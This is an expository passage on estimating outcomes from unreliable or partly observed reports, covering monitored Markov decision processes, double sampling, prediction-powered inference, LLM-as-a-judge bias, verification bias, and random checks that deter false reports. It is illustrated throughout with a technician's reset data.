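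When actions also change the state, some rewards are never worth observing. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning the reward for that position can't improve a player's choices. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, which treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state, much as the formula for V(b) does.

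### Monitored decision processes

An agent often can't check the outcome on demand. The engineer may be on another job or may have to be booked days ahead. Monitored Markov decision processes, introduced in 2024, represent this by adding a second process, the monitor, to the environment. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and its rewards are usually negative. At each step the environment produces a reward for what the agent did, and the monitor shows the agent either that reward or a blank. The agent aims to maximise the sum of both kinds of reward, including those it never sees.

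So a blank doesn't mean zero. If a household robot spills water while the owner is out, the floor is just as wet.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses the example of a corridor to explain why optimism fails when rewards are hidden. There is a small coin at the left end, close to where the agent starts, and a large coin at the far right. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes at first that both coins are worth a lot. It goes to the left one because that is nearer, and it doesn't push the button because doing so carries a penalty and seems to bring no benefit. It collects the coin without seeing its value, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and does the same thing again. If rewards were visible, the agent would have lowered its estimate after collecting the first small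 coin and gone right.

Their algorithm separates exploring from collecting reward. At each step t, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often and counts how many times it has tried it, N. If log t / N is above a threshold, the agent goes to that combination and tries it. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. It learns to reach any given combination by rewarding itself for arriving, which it can always observe. Parisi and colleagues prove that the share of time spent exploring falls to zero and that the agent's choices converge to the best ones. The proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can see each reward under some circumstances, and that the monitor never shows a false reward.

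The experiments compared the new algorithm with five others on small grids, with 100 runs of each. Pure optimism did best when the agent could see every reward and its moves had predictable results, but it settled on worse behaviour when half the non-zero rewards were hidden at random. Only the new algorithm found the best behaviour in the great majority of runs under every kind of monitor.

Some outcomes can never be observed, for example when an engineer can never get into certain houses. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that assumes the worst about such rewards. It looks for the behaviour that does best in the worst case consistent with what it can observe. If it assumed the worst too early, it would avoid actions whose rewards it could observe with more effort, so the algorithm reserves some episodes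 just for trying to observe rewards it hasn't yet seen.

This gave the first guarantee for a limited number of steps. With high probability, the agent comes close to its target in all but a limited number of steps, and that number rises in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If the engineer turns up for one request in 20, the bound is 20 times as large as if he always came. Kazemipour and colleagues also show that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence. In tests, their method beat Parisi and colleagues' algorithm on 43 of 48 problems and matched it on the other five. When they told the agent in advance how one unreliable monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

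These algorithms keep a separate record for every state. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, instead use neural networks so an agent can apply what it learns from checked cases to unchecked ones. Their simulated robot waters plants in a room where it sees rewards only in the left half. It learned to water the plants on the right almost equally well. But it also watered cacti in the right half about as often as the plants, though watering them brought a penalty it couldn't see.

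One remedy was to train 500 networks on the same checked cases and choose behaviour that did well even by the lowest estimates from random samples of ten networks. When there were unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half, the resulting cautious robot watered one kind about a fifth as often as the ordinary robot did, without neglecting the familiar plants. It can't detect whether the unfamiliar plants needed water, so its caution may harm them unnoticed. The technician takes the same kind of risk if she checks copper lines and applies the results to fibre.

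### Correcting many reports with a few checks

The technician can estimate a success rate by combining a few direct checks with the reports she already has. The statistician Aaron Tenenbein described this design in 1970 and called it double sampling. She uses the checked cases to estimate the chance of a cure when the report is yes and when it is no. She then averages the two chances, weighting them by the shares of yes and no among all her reports.

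Suppose she has 10,000 unchecked reports on resets, 8,300 of them yeses, and sends engineers to another 200 customers chosen at random. Of these, 160 said yes and 36 of their lines work. The other 40 said no and 2 of their lines work. Yeses make up 82.9% of all 10,200 reports, so the estimate is

0.829 × 36/160 + 0.171 × 2/40 = 0.195.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same kind of data but allows any prediction in place of the report. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) show how to get valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the program that makes the predictions. *PERRY* (2025) gives the estimate of an average as the mean prediction over the unchecked cases plus the mean error over the checked ones. For the technician, this is 0.83 + (0.19 - 0.80) = 0.22.

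That puts full weight on the reports, which these reports don't deserve. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, adds a weight λ that the method sets from the data. In the form that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives, the estimate is

success rate in checks + λ × (favourable share in unchecked cases - favourable share in checked cases).

The reports are ignored when λ is 0 and get full weight when it is 1. For the technician's data, the best λ is about 0.17, which gives an estimate of 0.19 + 0.17 × 0.03, or 19.5%, the same as from double sampling. Its variance is the variance of (outcome - λ × report) divided by 200, plus λ² times the variance of the reports divided by 10,000. That comes to 0.149 / 200 + 0.004 / 10,000 = 0.00075. The standard error is therefore 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 14% to 25%.

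| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at face value | 83% | 82% to 84% |
| Checks alone | 19% | 14% to 24% |
| Reports at full weight (λ = 1) | 22% | 15% to 29% |
| Reports at the best weight (λ = 0.17) | 19.5% | 14% to 25% |
| Rogan-Gladen, with s and f from the checks | 35% | 8% to 63% |

The checks remove the bias, but the 10,000 reports add almost no precision. The precision they can add depends on the squared correlation between reports and outcomes, which is 1/39 here. Even with unlimited reports, 200 checks would give only as much precision as about 205 checks alone. If f were 0.05 instead of 0.80, they would give as much as about 750.

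The Rogan-Gladen estimator does badly because it uses the checks only to estimate s and f and then divides by the small gap between them. But *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that it stays valid when successes are more common among the checked cases than among the rest, as long as a report depends only on the outcome. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation.

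The same paper shows how to divide checks between true successes and true failures. With the technician's error rates, she should check about seven failures for every success, because most of the uncertainty comes from f. She usually can't choose this mix, because she can't tell successes from failures before the visit. A developer can choose it by having people grade a language model's answers before running the automated judge on them.

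A judge's error rates can change with the model it grades, so rates measured on one model may be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests this with two models answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, one judge's gap s - f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one case, when both models shared the same error rates, the corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. In the paper's simulations, the correction was worse than no correction when the two gaps differed by 0.3. The technician made the same mistake when she applied the f for router customers to resets, and she can avoid it by checking some of each.

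### Which cases to check

Many companies investigate only complaints. If the technician sends engineers only to customers who said no, they will find that 1 line in 17 works. She then knows the outcome for 17 customers in every 100, but not for the 83 who said yes. The success rate could be anywhere from 1% to 84%, and f could be from 0 to 0.84.

She would learn much more by checking only the yeses. She would find that 19 of every 83 praised lines work, so the overall success rate is between 19% and 36% and f is at least 0.79. Checking yeses is also a better way to test the company's claim. Finding a broken line behind a yes multiplies the odds of flattery by 45, while finding one behind a no multiplies them by only 1.26, because most noes are true under both hypotheses. For estimating the success rate, about nine checks in ten should go to yeses, which is close to the share that random selection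 would give them.

Checking some of each can still mislead her if she ignores how she chose them. Suppose that after 1,000 resets she checks all 170 noes but only one yes in ten:

| | Works | Broken | Checked | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 19 | 64 | 83 | 830 |
| No | 10 | 160 | 170 | 170 |

If she counted only the checked cases, she would find that 64 of 224 failures had received a yes and conclude that f is 0.29. She would estimate s at 19 / 29, or 0.66, and her success rate at 11%.

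Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients with a positive test are more likely to have the biopsy that settles the diagnosis, so a study of biopsied patients makes the test look better at finding disease than it is. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. For the technician, the correction amounts to counting each checked yes ten times. Her yeses then represent 190 working and 640 broken lines, which gives s = 0.95, f = 0.80 and a success rate of 20%.

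The correction works only if her choice of which cases to check depends on nothing related to the outcome except the report. If she checked only praised resets whose customers later rang back, about 98% of the lines she checked would be broken instead of 77%, and weighting by yes and no could not correct that.

### Checks that can be wrong

Engineers also make mistakes. If the engineer passes 10% of broken lines because the fault happens to be absent when he visits, he will find fewer failures, but each one he finds is still 45 times more probable under flattery than under the company's account. False alarms do more harm. If he also declares 5% of working lines broken, the ratio drops to about 11, because real failures behind a yes are so rare under the company's account that most of the failures he reported would be false alarms. One reported failure would then raise the technician's belief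 in flattery from 5% to only about 37%, so she would keep using resets and would need a second visit.

If the engineer's mistakes are independent of the customer's, the methods for several unreliable reporters can at least estimate how often he makes them. Mistakes they share are worse. If he relies on the same green light on the router, he will repeat the customer's report, and f will seem low no matter how many visits he makes.

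The methods for correcting reports mostly do not address this problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* treats human grading as the truth and assumes that the graders have settled any disagreements. The algorithms for monitored decision processes assume that the monitor shows either the true reward or no reward, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave false rewards to future work.

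### Reporters who know about the check

Suppose customers who expect an engineer look at their connection before answering, so only 10% of those with broken lines say yes. Everyone else behaves as before. The technician announces 200 visits, compares the answers with what the engineers find, and measures f at 0.10. She applies this figure to her other customers and again wrongly concludes that resets cure 86% of lines, this time based on real checks.

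The outcomes alone would still give the right success rate, since 20% of the visited lines work. But any method that combines them with unchecked reports would give a wrong estimate. Reports and outcomes would be strongly correlated among the checked cases, so prediction-powered inference would give the reports a weight of about 0.7 and estimate the success rate at nearly 60%.

She can detect this without more visits by comparing the share of yeses among answers from customers expecting a visit with the share among the rest. If she chooses whom to check at random and the choice doesn't affect the answers, the two shares should be about equal. Here they are 27% and 83%. It is safer still to choose which cases to check only after receiving the answers. This also helps when workers would take more care if they expected an inspection, which would make even the checked outcomes unrepresentative.

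Sometimes the aim of checking is to change how reporters behave. Suppose a contractor earns £10 for each repair he reports as successful, but pays a £100 penalty instead if a check finds the report false. If the company checks each report with probability π, a false report earns him 10(1 - π) - 100π on average, which is negative once π is above 1/11. Checking one report in ten at random is therefore enough to make lying unprofitable, provided he doesn't know which reports will be checked. An agent that checks at first and then stops would lose this effect. The checks might find no false reports for years, but only because the contractor expected them to continue.
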